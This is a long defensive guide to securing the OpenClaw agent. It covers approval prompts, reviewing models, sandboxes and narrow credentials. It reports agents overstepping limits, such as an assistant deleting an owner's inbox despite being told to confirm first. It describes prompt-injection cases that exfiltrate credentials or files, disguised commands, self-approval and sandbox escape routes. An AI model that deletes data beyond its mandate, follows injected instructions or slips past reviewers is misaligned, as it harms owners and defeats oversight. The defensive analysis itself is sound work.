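OpenClaw's audit tries to infer the type of installation, while other audits rely on the administrator to specify it. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit organisation, publishes widely used configuration guides called CIS Benchmarks, many of which have two profiles. Level 1 contains basic measures that should rarely interfere with normal use, and Level 2 adds stricter ones for places where security matters more than convenience. The administrator chooses a profile before the scan, so the same setting can be acceptable under Level 1 and fail under Level 2.

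A similar choice would suit OpenClaw, with one profile for machines without personal data and another for everyday computers. The audit could then report full mode as `info` on the machine that sorts receipts and as a stronger warning on the laptop. The owner would have to say truthfully which kind of machine it is, but that is easier than having the audit infer it from chat settings.

OpenClaw already has a tool that works partly like this, although it is aimed at companies. OpenClaw's *Policy* describes a plugin that reads a separate file of the operator's requirements, such as "no agent may run commands in full mode", and reports any setting that departs from them. The plugin does not block anything itself. An agent can have its own rules, as long as they are no weaker than the general ones.

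The plugin also handles missing information better than the April audit did. If a rule concerns the approvals file and that file is missing or unreadable, the plugin reports that it could not check the rule. If the file is readable but has no default `security` value, the plugin treats the value as `full`, as OpenClaw would. The April audit treated a blank in the gateway's configuration as `deny`. However, the plugin checks only rules that someone has written, so it doesn't help an operator who never thought about command permissions.

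Vulnerability management has a more formal way to record exceptions, the VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement. This is a machine-readable note, usually from a software supplier, on whether a known vulnerability affects a particular product. The status can be "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". A supplier who chooses "not affected" has to explain why, often by picking a standard reason, such as that the product doesn't contain the vulnerable code or that an attacker cannot control that code.

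VEX's standard reasons would be a useful model for OpenClaw's suppressions. VEX itself doesn't fit full mode directly, because each statement refers to a recognised vulnerability and OpenClaw's developers don't regard full mode as one. A suppression's reason can be any text, even "annoying", whereas a standard reason is a claim that somebody else can test. For example, "An attacker cannot control the input" would be a fair reason on the receipts machine, but a colleague reviewing the list could see at once that it was false on a laptop that reads mail. OpenClaw's suppressions also have no documented expiry date, so an exception made for a week's experiment lasts until someone deletes it.

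### What a clean report leaves open

A configuration file records the setting but not who chose it or why. The audit comes closest to detecting intent when two settings contradict each other. It warns when an operator has denied the file-writing tools but left the assistant with `exec`, since the operator probably wanted a read-only assistant and doesn't have one. It also warns when an operator has configured the sandbox in detail but left it off. These are some of its most useful findings, because the operator likely thinks a protection is in place when it isn't. Full mode alone doesn't contradict any other setting, so the audit can't distinguish an informed choice from an accident.

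The check for several users also relies on clues, including open chat policies, configured groups and rules that accept any sender. OpenClaw (2026) added the check in release 2026.2.24 to flag gateways that more than one person probably uses. An owner who sets up a group containing only themselves and the assistant could trigger the warning. A family whose members each have an approved private chat might not, because that setup doesn't require a configured group. A separate check catches some of these cases by looking for several senders who share one conversation.

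The catalogue has no entry for a Full Access session or for a scheduled job with a fixed shell command, both of which can bypass the command policy. The catalogue is incomplete, so the audit may still check for them, but an operator who relies on a strict policy should review open sessions and scheduled jobs separately.

The audit's overall accuracy is hard to judge. The April test file has five tests for the command checks, each confirming that certain settings do or do not produce a particular finding. Such tests catch programming errors, but they are based on the developers' assumptions. None covers an open channel with the command policy unset, where the code treated a permissive default as a refusal. Measuring accuracy would require running the audit on realistic installations with known dangers and counting the missed dangers and false alarms.

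Even a perfectly accurate audit would only describe permissions. It cannot predict whether the model will obey an instruction hidden in an email. The closest it comes is flagging small or outdated models. It would not have saved Summer Yue's inbox either, because her assistant needed access to her mail to do its job.

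## Approval by a person or by a second model

An audit can list an assistant's permissions, but it doesn't determine whether a particular command should run. When a policy neither allows nor forbids a command outright, a person or a second model has to decide. OpenClaw's `ask` mode sends the command to a person, while its `auto` mode sends it to a second model first. Anthropic and OpenAI have published tests of the reviewing models in Claude Code and Codex.

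### What an approval prompt shows

The Mac prompt in OpenClaw shows the command and its folder, and lets the owner refuse it, allow it once or sometimes always allow it. It also names the agent that requested the command and the computer that would run it, which may not be the Mac showing the prompt. The owner has to press Command-Return to approve a command, not just Return, which makes it harder to approve one by accident while typing.

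Owners can also answer from a phone. In iMessage, they can react with a Like to allow the command once or a Dislike to refuse it, but they have to type a reply to give lasting approval. OpenClaw ignores reactions from its own account on other devices so that the assistant can't approve its own request.

On the Mac, an assistant that can control the mouse and keyboard could approve its own requests. OpenClaw keeps its approval panels out of the assistant's screenshots and blocks the assistant's built-in mouse and keyboard control while a prompt is waiting. These guards don't cover browser automation or other companies' automation programs, so the developers advise against combining approval prompts with unrestricted computer control when the operator doesn't trust the model.

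A command often describes its effects poorly. The `rsync` command in the earlier backup example doesn't show how many photos it would delete. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line. OpenClaw can add a plain summary when a tool supplies one, such as how many people would receive an email and whether they are outside the organisation, but it doesn't work these facts out from a shell command.

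### What an approval covers

"Allow once" covers a single run of the exact request. In OpenClaw, "always" normally covers the same command with the same arguments in the same folder. But when OpenClaw runs a session through Codex, choosing "Allow Always" for an external tool can permit that tool with any arguments. An owner who meant to approve publishing one web page may have approved publishing every later one too. In Codex itself, according to OpenAI's *running codex safely*, a user can approve a type of action for the rest of the session.

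Things can also change between the prompt and the run. Suppose the owner reads `report.py` and approves `python3 report.py`, and another program rewrites the script a second before it runs. To prevent this, OpenClaw records what the command involves before it shows the prompt, and checks again just before launch:

| What changes after the prompt appears | What OpenClaw does |
|---|---|
| The command or folder in a request to a paired device | Runs the version that the owner approved |
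| An environment variable in a request to a paired device | Refuses to run it |
| The program that the name `python3` refers to | Refuses to run it |
| The contents of `report.py` | Refuses to run it |
| The host's policy, so that it no longer permits the command | Refuses to run it |
| The task that made the request, because someone cancelled it | Ignores a late approval |

OpenClaw checks the program's location. If the assistant's account could modify the program, OpenClaw also compares a hash, a short fingerprint of the program's contents. If a command runs a script and OpenClaw can't identify exactly one file to check, it refuses to create the approval.

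Much of this is recent. *v2026.8.1*, OpenClaw's security notes for the August release, lists the check on script contents and the rule that ties each reusable approval to exact arguments and a folder. Lasting approvals from earlier versions had no folder attached, so they stopped working after the upgrade.

### "Confirm before acting"

None of these checks applied when Summer Yue's assistant began deleting her inbox despite her instruction to "confirm before acting". Yan (2026) cites the incident in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit.

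An instruction to ask before acting works only if it remains in the model's input, the model recognises that deleting an email counts as acting, and the model produces a question instead of a tool call. If any of these steps fails, the tool call goes to the gateway like any other. A check in the gateway's code doesn't depend on these steps, so the owner doesn't have to notice the mistake and stop the assistant in time.

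According to Anthropic, an instruction can be lost when Claude Code compacts a long conversation, replacing older messages with a summary. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions and treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block matching ones, so compliance no longer depends only on the model doing the work. But the reviewing model rereads the conversation each time, so it too can miss an instruction that compaction has removed. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which Claude Code enforces whatever the conversation contains.

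A check in code still protects only the actions it covers. OpenClaw's command approvals apply to shell commands on the host. If an assistant deletes mail with a shell command, `ask` mode holds the first deletion for approval unless the command is on the allowlist. If it uses a separate mail tool, command approvals don't apply, and the owner needs an approval rule for that tool. The rule should let the owner approve deletions in batches, since someone asked to approve 500 of them one by one will probably stop reading the requests.

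### How closely people read prompts

Claude Code users approved 93% of requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so a high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. They were clearly reading those plans, though they may have rejected them because they disliked the approach rather than because they saw a danger.

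Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them that it was measuring their approvals. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

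The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than an owner would. Anthropic also used the result to justify a new default for its own product. Neither point easily explains the drop from 17% to 5%, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, but the drop fits earlier research on habituation, the tendency to pay less attention to a warning each time it appears. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, summarises that research and adds that showing people a request doesn't ensure they understand it. It also cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users more often approve actions automatically, but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may be watching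 the work as a whole instead of checking each step.

According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt hadn't given enough information (some reports involved both). Since all 290 reports describe problems, they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

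People did much better in Yan's August 2026 study, which tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Eleven of the assistant's actions were necessary for the task, and seven went beyond it. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the unnecessary ones. They faced only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain words, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The unnecessary actions were also fairly mild. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many real travellers would welcome. Only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

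Another 35 participants first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but the share of unnecessary activity they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among participants who had to approve each action. Participants had explicitly approved nearly all of the unnecessary activity that got through. Assignment wasn't fully random, because Yan put the later recruits only in the rule-writing group. Still, writing "ask" into a rule evidently did not make people stricter when they were prompted.

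An assistant may not need to ask for every permission, because some of the user's answers are predictable. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which of their data it could share in a range of scenarios, including health, finance and entertainment. Participants' choices were fairly consistent within a context and often resembled other people's. A model trained on these choices predicted decisions with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% for its high-confidence predictions. With no record of a person's earlier choices, accuracy was 66.9%, and one to four earlier queries raised it by 10.8%.

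This supports asking a few questions early and fewer later, at least for sharing data. But the study measured agreement with what people said they wanted, and participants often granted too much or too little. A model that predicts an owner's answers perfectly would also approve the dangerous commands that the owner approves without reading.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

The earlier estimate that up to about five prompts a day could be worth the interruption treated all prompts alike. To decide which commands should trigger a prompt, let *p* be the chance that a command is harmful, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful command, *L* the loss if it runs, and *c* the cost of the interruption.

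Without a prompt, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a prompt, the owner always pays *c*, and the harm still happens if the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The prompt is cheaper when

*c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* < *p* × *L*

which simplifies to

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The rule assumes that a refusal prevents the whole loss. If people sometimes refuse harmless commands, the cost of those mistakes belongs in *c*.

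In this example with invented numbers, an assistant runs 200 commands a day, and one in 20,000 is harmful. The owner catches half the harmful ones. A harmful command costs $5,000, and each interruption costs $0.50, for one minute of the owner's time at $30 an hour. In Yan's study, people who approved every action took about eight seconds per decision, but a real interruption also breaks the owner's concentration and keeps the assistant waiting.

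A prompt is then worth 1/20,000 × 0.5 × $5,000, or $0.125, which is only a quarter of its cost. Now suppose that four of the 200 commands carry 90% of the risk, perhaps because they delete files or send data to other people:

| | All 200 commands | The riskiest four | The other 196 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each command is harmful | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 444 | 1 in 196,000 |
| Benefit of each prompt | $0.125 | $5.63 | $0.013 |
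| Cost of each prompt | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Benefit minus cost, per day | −$75.00 | +$20.50 | −$95.50 |

Asking for approval of the four risky commands is worth more than ten times its cost, but asking about the rest wastes nearly $100 a day. With these figures, a prompt is worth its cost when the chance of harm is above one in 5,000.

The assumption that the owner catches half of the harmful commands is generous. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, each prompt about a risky command is worth $1.53. At the 5% rate that testers managed after 50 prompts, it is worth $0.56, barely more than it costs. An owner who answers 200 prompts a day is likely to catch close to 5%. Unnecessary prompts therefore waste time and make the necessary ones less effective.

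A reviewing model changes both *d* and *c*. If it catches 89% of harmful commands, as Claude Code's did in the same experiment, and costs one cent per command, reviewing each of the 200 commands is worth about $0.22. It can therefore make sense to have a model check every command even when it doesn't make sense to ask a person about every one.

*p* is the hardest of the four numbers to estimate. An owner can guess how bad it would be to lose a photo archive, but has little basis for saying whether one command in 20,000 or one in 2,000 is harmful. Ranking commands by risk is easier than estimating the probability for each, and the ranking is enough to decide which ones to ask about first.

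### Disguised commands

The calculation treats *p* and *d* as fixed, which suits accidents better than attacks. An attacker who has manipulated the model can choose a command that looks routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which is commonly used to install packages but runs whatever code the script contains. Such a command can do as much damage as an obviously hostile one, but the reviewer is less likely to catch it.

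If a disguise lowers *d* from 0.5 to 0.02, a prompt about one of the four risky commands is worth about $0.23 instead of $5.63, which is less than the prompt costs, although the danger hasn't changed. The attacker could also do the damage through one of the other 196 commands, or wait until the owner has approved 50 harmless requests in a row.

Some disguised commands are easy to expose. For example, `bash -c "rm -rf ~/something"` hides a deletion inside a shell call. OpenClaw can highlight the `rm` in the prompt, although highlighting is off by default. The Mac prompt also shows invisible characters.

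*Shall We Approve?* (2026) points out that harm inside a script is harder to detect because the text of the command doesn't reveal it. It proposes Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox and records what changes. A reviewing model then compares the changes with the task, and Caper reverses them if the model blocks the command. In the backup example, the reviewer would see a record of thousands of photos deleted from the backup drive, rather than the word `--delete`. This works best for changes to files, since a sent email can't be reversed.

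### How the reviewing models work

The automatic reviewers in OpenClaw, Codex and Claude Code receive different information and choose from different options. The table shows their documented behaviour in late 2026, except for the list of what OpenClaw's reviewer receives, which dates from May.

| | OpenClaw `auto` | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Eligible shell commands that aren't on the allowlist | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and tool calls that need approval | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project |
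| What it reads | The command, arguments, folder, computer, names of environment variables, and OpenClaw's analysis of the command | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the request | The user's messages, the project's instruction file, and tool calls without their outputs |
| Possible verdicts | Allow once, deny, or ask a person | Approve or deny | Allow or block |
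| What happens after repeated denials | A person decides after three in a row on the gateway's computer | Codex stops the current turn after three in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews | Claude Code asks the user after three in a row, or 20 in a session |

OpenClaw's May list doesn't include the conversation. A reviewer with only the listed information can recognise that deleting a photo folder is risky, but it has to guess or ask whether the owner requested the deletion. In a post about their security plans, OpenClaw's developers say the question users care about is "did I want this to happen?"

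The developers have since given the reviewer more freedom. In May it could allow only low-risk commands, and everything else went to a person. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, the reviewer can now allow a medium-risk command once, or deny a command and give the agent a reason. Failed reviews still go to a person, as do commands that start certain kinds of shell, because the shell may run startup files that OpenClaw hasn't checked. To protect against prompt injection, the May post says, a person also decides when a command contains text meant to instruct the reviewer.

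Claude Code's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the outputs of tools. If the agent follows an instruction on a web page to send a password file to a stranger, the reviewer receives only the user's request and the command to send the file, which don't match. Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the reviewer to approve a command. A separate check scans web pages, files and other tool results for hostile instructions before the agent reads them.

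Leaving out this material also makes some actions harder to judge. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel their job and the agent tries to cancel job `abc123`. The reviewer can't tell whether the agent got that ID from a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Codex's reviewer can read the list, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that it can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. But the same outputs could carry an attacker's text to the reviewer.

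Claude Code reviews each action in up to two stages to save time. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same information again and reasons before it decides. If the user has written a rule that requires a prompt, Claude Code still asks the user, whatever the reviewer would have decided.

The user can overrule a denial, within limits. In Claude Code, telling the agent it can force-push (overwrite the history of a shared project) only works if the message names the branch. Codex users can select a denied action and approve one retry of that action, though the reviewer may still refuse it.

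### How often the reviewers are wrong

A reviewer can allow a harmful action or block a harmless one. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, reported OpenAI's results in April. Anthropic's come from its engineering article and its August announcement:

| Reviewer | What the test contained | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6 | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allowed 17% |
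| Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders | Allowed 5.7% |
| Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6 | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless ones |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | The dangerous commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers | Allowed 11% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research | Allowed 7%, down from 12% before Anthropic's fixes |
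| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of an agent going too far | Allowed 9.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections that ran code, stole secrets or uploaded data | Allowed 0.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Real requests by OpenAI staff's agents, which users had approved | Refused 0.9% |

Readers can't use these figures to rank the two products, because each company used its own test cases. The figures also come from tests of older reviewing models. Claude Code now uses Sonnet 5 by default, and *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), a November study, ran Codex with a newer reviewing model than the one OpenAI tested in April. OpenClaw's pages on `auto` mode give no error rates, and a single figure would mean little because operators choose the reviewing model.

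The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday mistakes because it comes from real actions, but it is also the least precise. With about nine misses out of 52, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The November study's main finding is that these reviewers do better with an explicit statement of what the user has authorised.

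Codex's 0.7% miss rate for prompt injection covers only the three kinds of attack in the table. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the share that the reviewer caught fell from 99.3% to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not serious and that human researchers often agreed with the reviewer. They also report that attackers in their tests sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands.

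Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test whole products by running 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, whereas 5.83% succeeded against Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Auto-review. Much of the difference came from the models, since attacks on recent Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks off. The reviewer mattered more for Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the Codex figure may already have been out of date.

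Evidence from real use is weaker but points in the same direction. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The people who chose each mode may have been doing different work, so auto mode's reviewer may not explain the whole difference.

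In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this happened most often when Codex had full access, with neither a sandbox nor automatic review (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to point the variable `$HOME`, which normally refers to the user's home folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the home folder by mistake. No attacker was involved, and a reviewer would have had a chance to stop the command.

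### When the reviewer asks a person

When a reviewing model refers difficult cases to a person, the result depends on the person's answer. In a third group in Yan's study, a model reviewed the assistant's actions before 44 participants saw them. It flagged all seven actions that went beyond the task, along with three that the task required. The participants still approved 46% of the actions that went beyond the task.

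Having a person review every command the model allows also adds little protection. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. An owner who reads every command carefully could do better, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

When the reviewer denies an action, the agent can often find another way without asking anyone. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials, so only three actions reached the user, who would have had to answer 720 prompts under manual approval.

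## Isolating the assistant from what it could damage

A sandbox limits the files, networks and accounts that any command can reach, even when nobody recognises the command as harmful. In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 Codex actions, more than nine in ten needed no reviewer because they stayed inside a sandbox.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes an attack that approval would probably not have stopped. In a February security exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a ready-made prompt. Along with routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read a file of Amazon cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, a reviewer checking whether the user wanted the action would have found nothing unusual. Anthropic concluded that only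 limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the attack.

### OpenClaw's container sandbox

A container is a restricted environment that has its own view of the file system but shares the host computer's kernel. OpenClaw can run an agent's commands and file tools in a container, but this sandbox is off by default.

When an operator turns on sandboxing, OpenClaw uses the container program Docker unless the operator chooses something else. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, as of July 2026, the container has no network access and can't change its own system files. The assistant's tools can access a separate workspace instead of the owner's documents, so a command to delete the home folder wouldn't delete the owner's photos.

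The operator can widen this access by mounting folders from the host, which makes them visible inside the container. OpenClaw refuses to mount system folders and common credential locations such as `~/.ssh`. A mounted photo folder is as exposed as it would be without a sandbox, unless the operator makes it read-only. OpenClaw mounts folders with write access by default, so the operator can easily grant more access than intended.

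The `all` sandbox mode covers every session. The `non-main` mode covers group chats and other side sessions, but not the agent's main session. Under `non-main`, if the owner uses the main session to summarize a web page, a command hidden in that page could still run on the host.

Even when the assistant runs in a container, the gateway stays outside with its chat connections and logins. If the sandbox's tool policy allows a messaging tool, the assistant can send text out even if the container has no network access. Elevated mode can also run commands outside an ordinary sandbox, and a flaw in the kernel that the container shares with its host could let an attacker escape. OpenClaw's developers call the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary". It protects much better than an approval prompt, but less well than a separate computer.

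The restrictions also get in the way of ordinary work. The assistant can't download a package without a network, and the default container doesn't include Node, which some skills need.

What happens when there is no sandbox depends on the request and the settings:

| Situation | What OpenClaw does |
|---|---|
| Sandboxing is off, and the model doesn't specify where to run the command | Runs it on the host, usually the gateway's computer |
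| Sandboxing is off, and the model explicitly requests the sandbox | Refuses it |
| Sandboxing is on, but the default container image is missing | Refuses it and explains how to build the image |
| The user's role requires a sandbox, and OpenClaw can't create one | Refuses it |

An owner who wrongly assumes that sandboxing is on will therefore see no error in ordinary use. The command `openclaw sandbox explain` shows whether a session is in a sandbox. Claude Code's optional command sandbox is more lenient when it fails to start. By default, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, although an administrator can make this a hard failure.

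### Codex's workspace sandbox

Codex, by contrast, starts with its sandbox on, which limits file changes to the current workspace and blocks network access. As of June 2026, the workspace includes temporary folders, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Any program that a command starts inherits the sandbox's limits, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*.

Some folders inside the project are also read-only, including `.git`, which holds the project's version history, and `.codex`, which holds Codex settings. A file written inside a sandbox can cause trouble outside it later. For example, Git can run scripts from its own folder when the user saves a change. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* similarly warns that a sandboxed Claude Code session that can edit configuration files could add commands that run unsandboxed at the next launch.

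Codex's default limits mainly restrict writing files rather than reading them. To stop Codex from reading private keys or password files, users can add rules that deny it access to particular paths. OpenAI's *Permissions* described these rules as a beta feature in July 2026. OpenClaw's container, with its default settings, hides more of the owner's files, but the owner has to turn it on.

### The effect on permission prompts

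In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use of Claude Code. Claude Code could run commands inside the sandbox without asking, and it notified the user when a command tried to access something outside it.

The figure counts requests for permission, not accidents or successful attacks. Anthropic didn't report how many people the figure covers, over what period, or how it made the comparison. Its employees write software, and most of their files are in a project folder. A personal assistant that works across downloads, photos and mail would probably need to leave its sandbox more often.

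If the figure did hold, an owner who saw 50 prompts a day would see eight. That is still more than the five a day that the earlier estimate justified, but each remaining prompt would concern something outside the sandbox and would be more likely to deserve attention. An OpenClaw owner in full mode already sees almost no command prompts, so the benefit of a sandbox for them is protection.

Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* reports that before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or give Codex full access. Without a sandbox, OpenClaw users face a similar choice between `ask` and `full` modes, although an allowlist or `auto` mode makes the choice less stark.

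### A separate user account

Operating systems keep each user's private files separate, so an owner can create an account for the assistant and run the gateway from it. In full mode, the assistant could delete anything in its own account but not the owner's private files. This works only if the owner's file permissions exclude other users and the assistant's account has no administrator rights.

In the new account, the assistant still has network access and can use any login the owner stores there. The account also owns OpenClaw's configuration, so a manipulated assistant could rewrite `openclaw.json`. The owner has to share or copy each file the assistant needs, which is the main inconvenience.

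Codex's preferred Windows sandbox separates commands from the program that controls them. Setup creates dedicated accounts, including `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and Codex runs commands under them with restricted rights (InfoQ, 2026). Firewall rules can then control the commands' network access. The fallback mode instead uses a restricted version of the user's own account.

### A separate machine

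An assistant on a spare computer can't directly delete files that exist only on the owner's laptop, but connections between the two can undo the separation. If the owner pairs the laptop with the gateway, the assistant can run any commands on the laptop that the laptop's own approvals policy allows. If the spare computer syncs a photo folder through a cloud service, a deletion may spread to every device that shares the folder. The assistant may also be able to reach a network drive or other devices at home.

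OpenClaw can keep the gateway on its current machine and run only the sandboxed work on another. Over an ordinary SSH connection, it copies the workspace to the other machine once and doesn't automatically copy changes back. With OpenShell, a system for managing sandboxes, it copies changes back after each command by default, so damage to the remote workspace can also reach the original.

A virtual machine provides much of the same separation on one physical computer, because it has its own kernel. Anthropic uses one for Claude Cowork, its desktop assistant for general office work, because many of Cowork's users can't judge whether a shell command is safe. Code running in the virtual machine can reach only the folders the user has selected. The user can make a folder read-only, or let Claude add and change files but not delete them, which would suit an assistant that files scanned receipts.

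Anthropic first ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, but Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. It later moved out the part that talks to the user and decides what to do, and kept code execution inside. Companies also found that the isolation made Claude harder to monitor, because their security software couldn't inspect the inside of the virtual machine.

### Control of outgoing traffic

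An assistant with restricted file access can still upload the files it is allowed to read. Network restrictions can block those uploads, as well as downloads of malicious software. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file and network restrictions. Without network limits, a manipulated agent could send out private keys. It could also use unrestricted file access to change the system, escape the sandbox and regain network access.

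The usual way to limit an assistant's network access is a list of approved domains, which protects less than it seems to. Anthropic describes a flaw in Cowork that an outside party reported. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's domain was on the list, since Cowork can't work without contacting it. Anthropic fixed the flaw by accepting only requests that carried the virtual machine's own token. It now regards an approved domain as a "capability grant", because approving a domain also approves everything the assistant can do through it.

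In OpenClaw, a component called Proxyline sends the gateway's web traffic through a proxy that the operator provides, which controls what gets blocked. An address that passes a check beforehand can still be unsafe, because its domain name can resolve to a public server during the check and to a private one when the request goes out. By OpenClaw's own account, other programs it starts can bypass Proxyline. These may include shell commands run in full mode, so an operator who needs a firm limit should use a firewall outside the assistant's control or a container with no network access.

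If the model runs on a company's servers, none of these measures keeps what the assistant reads from that company.

### Separate accounts and narrow credentials

An online account needs different protection because its data is on someone else's server. Anyone with a credential for the account, such as a password or an access token, can use it from any machine. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use any credentials in its environment. In full mode on an everyday laptop, those credentials include any login stored in a file that the owner's user account can open.

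One defence is to keep credentials out of the assistant's environment. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the user's GitHub token. Before adding the token to a request, the proxy checks details such as whether the code is going to the permitted branch. In OpenClaw, sandboxed commands don't inherit the gateway's environment variables, where programs often keep keys. OpenClaw also withholds its managed GitHub login from these commands unless the owner opts in.

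Another defence is to limit what the credential can do or how long it lasts. OpenClaw can run coding work on temporary cloud machines whose credentials expire after ten minutes. A stolen credential soon stops working, but an attacker who controls the assistant can misuse it before it expires.

Keeping a token behind a proxy prevents theft but not every kind of misuse. If the proxy lets the assistant send code to one branch, a manipulated assistant can send harmful code to that branch without seeing the token.

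### A spare machine with a live mailbox

Suppose the owner runs OpenClaw in full mode on an old laptop with no personal files. They connect it to their main email account so it can watch for messages from their children's school. A stranger then sends an email containing hidden instructions, and the model follows them.

The owner's photos are safe because they are on another computer. But the assistant can search ten years of mail for a tax return and send it to the stranger, delete the inbox, or write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name. It could also request password resets from other websites and read the emailed links, which could give the stranger access to accounts the owner never connected. Erasing the old laptop afterwards would remove the assistant but wouldn't restore the deleted mail or recall what the assistant had sent.

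A stricter sandbox would not solve this, because isolation protects things by removing access to them, and the assistant needs access to the mail service to do its job. The connection it uses can carry both useful and harmful requests. If the owner blocks that connection, the mailbox is safe but the assistant can't read the school's messages.

The owner can still give it less access. Some mail services issue credentials that can read mail but not send or delete it. The owner could also create a mailbox for the assistant and automatically forward only the school's messages to it:

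| | Full access to the owner's mailbox | Read-only access to the owner's mailbox | The assistant's own mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it report school messages? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can it find an old invoice? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can it reply from the owner's address? | Yes | No | No |
| Can an attacker make it delete the owner's mail? | Yes | No | No |
| Can an attacker make it leak old private mail? | Yes | Yes, if it can send text by another route | No |

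Read-only access prevents deletion, but the assistant still needs some way to report to the owner, such as Telegram. If it can also message other people or visit websites, it can leak what it reads.

A separate mailbox is safer but less convenient. The owner has to set up the forwarding rule and keep it up to date, and the assistant will miss a message from a teacher who writes from a personal address. These drawbacks are minor if the assistant only watches for school emails. An owner who wants the assistant to answer all their mail can't use a separate mailbox, because the assistant would need the same ability to read and send mail that an attacker would misuse.

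## Choosing settings from a threat model

Most other settings involve the same trade-off between usefulness and risk as the choice of mailbox. Writing a short threat model first makes them easier to choose, because many settings then follow from facts the operator already knows.

### Six questions to answer first

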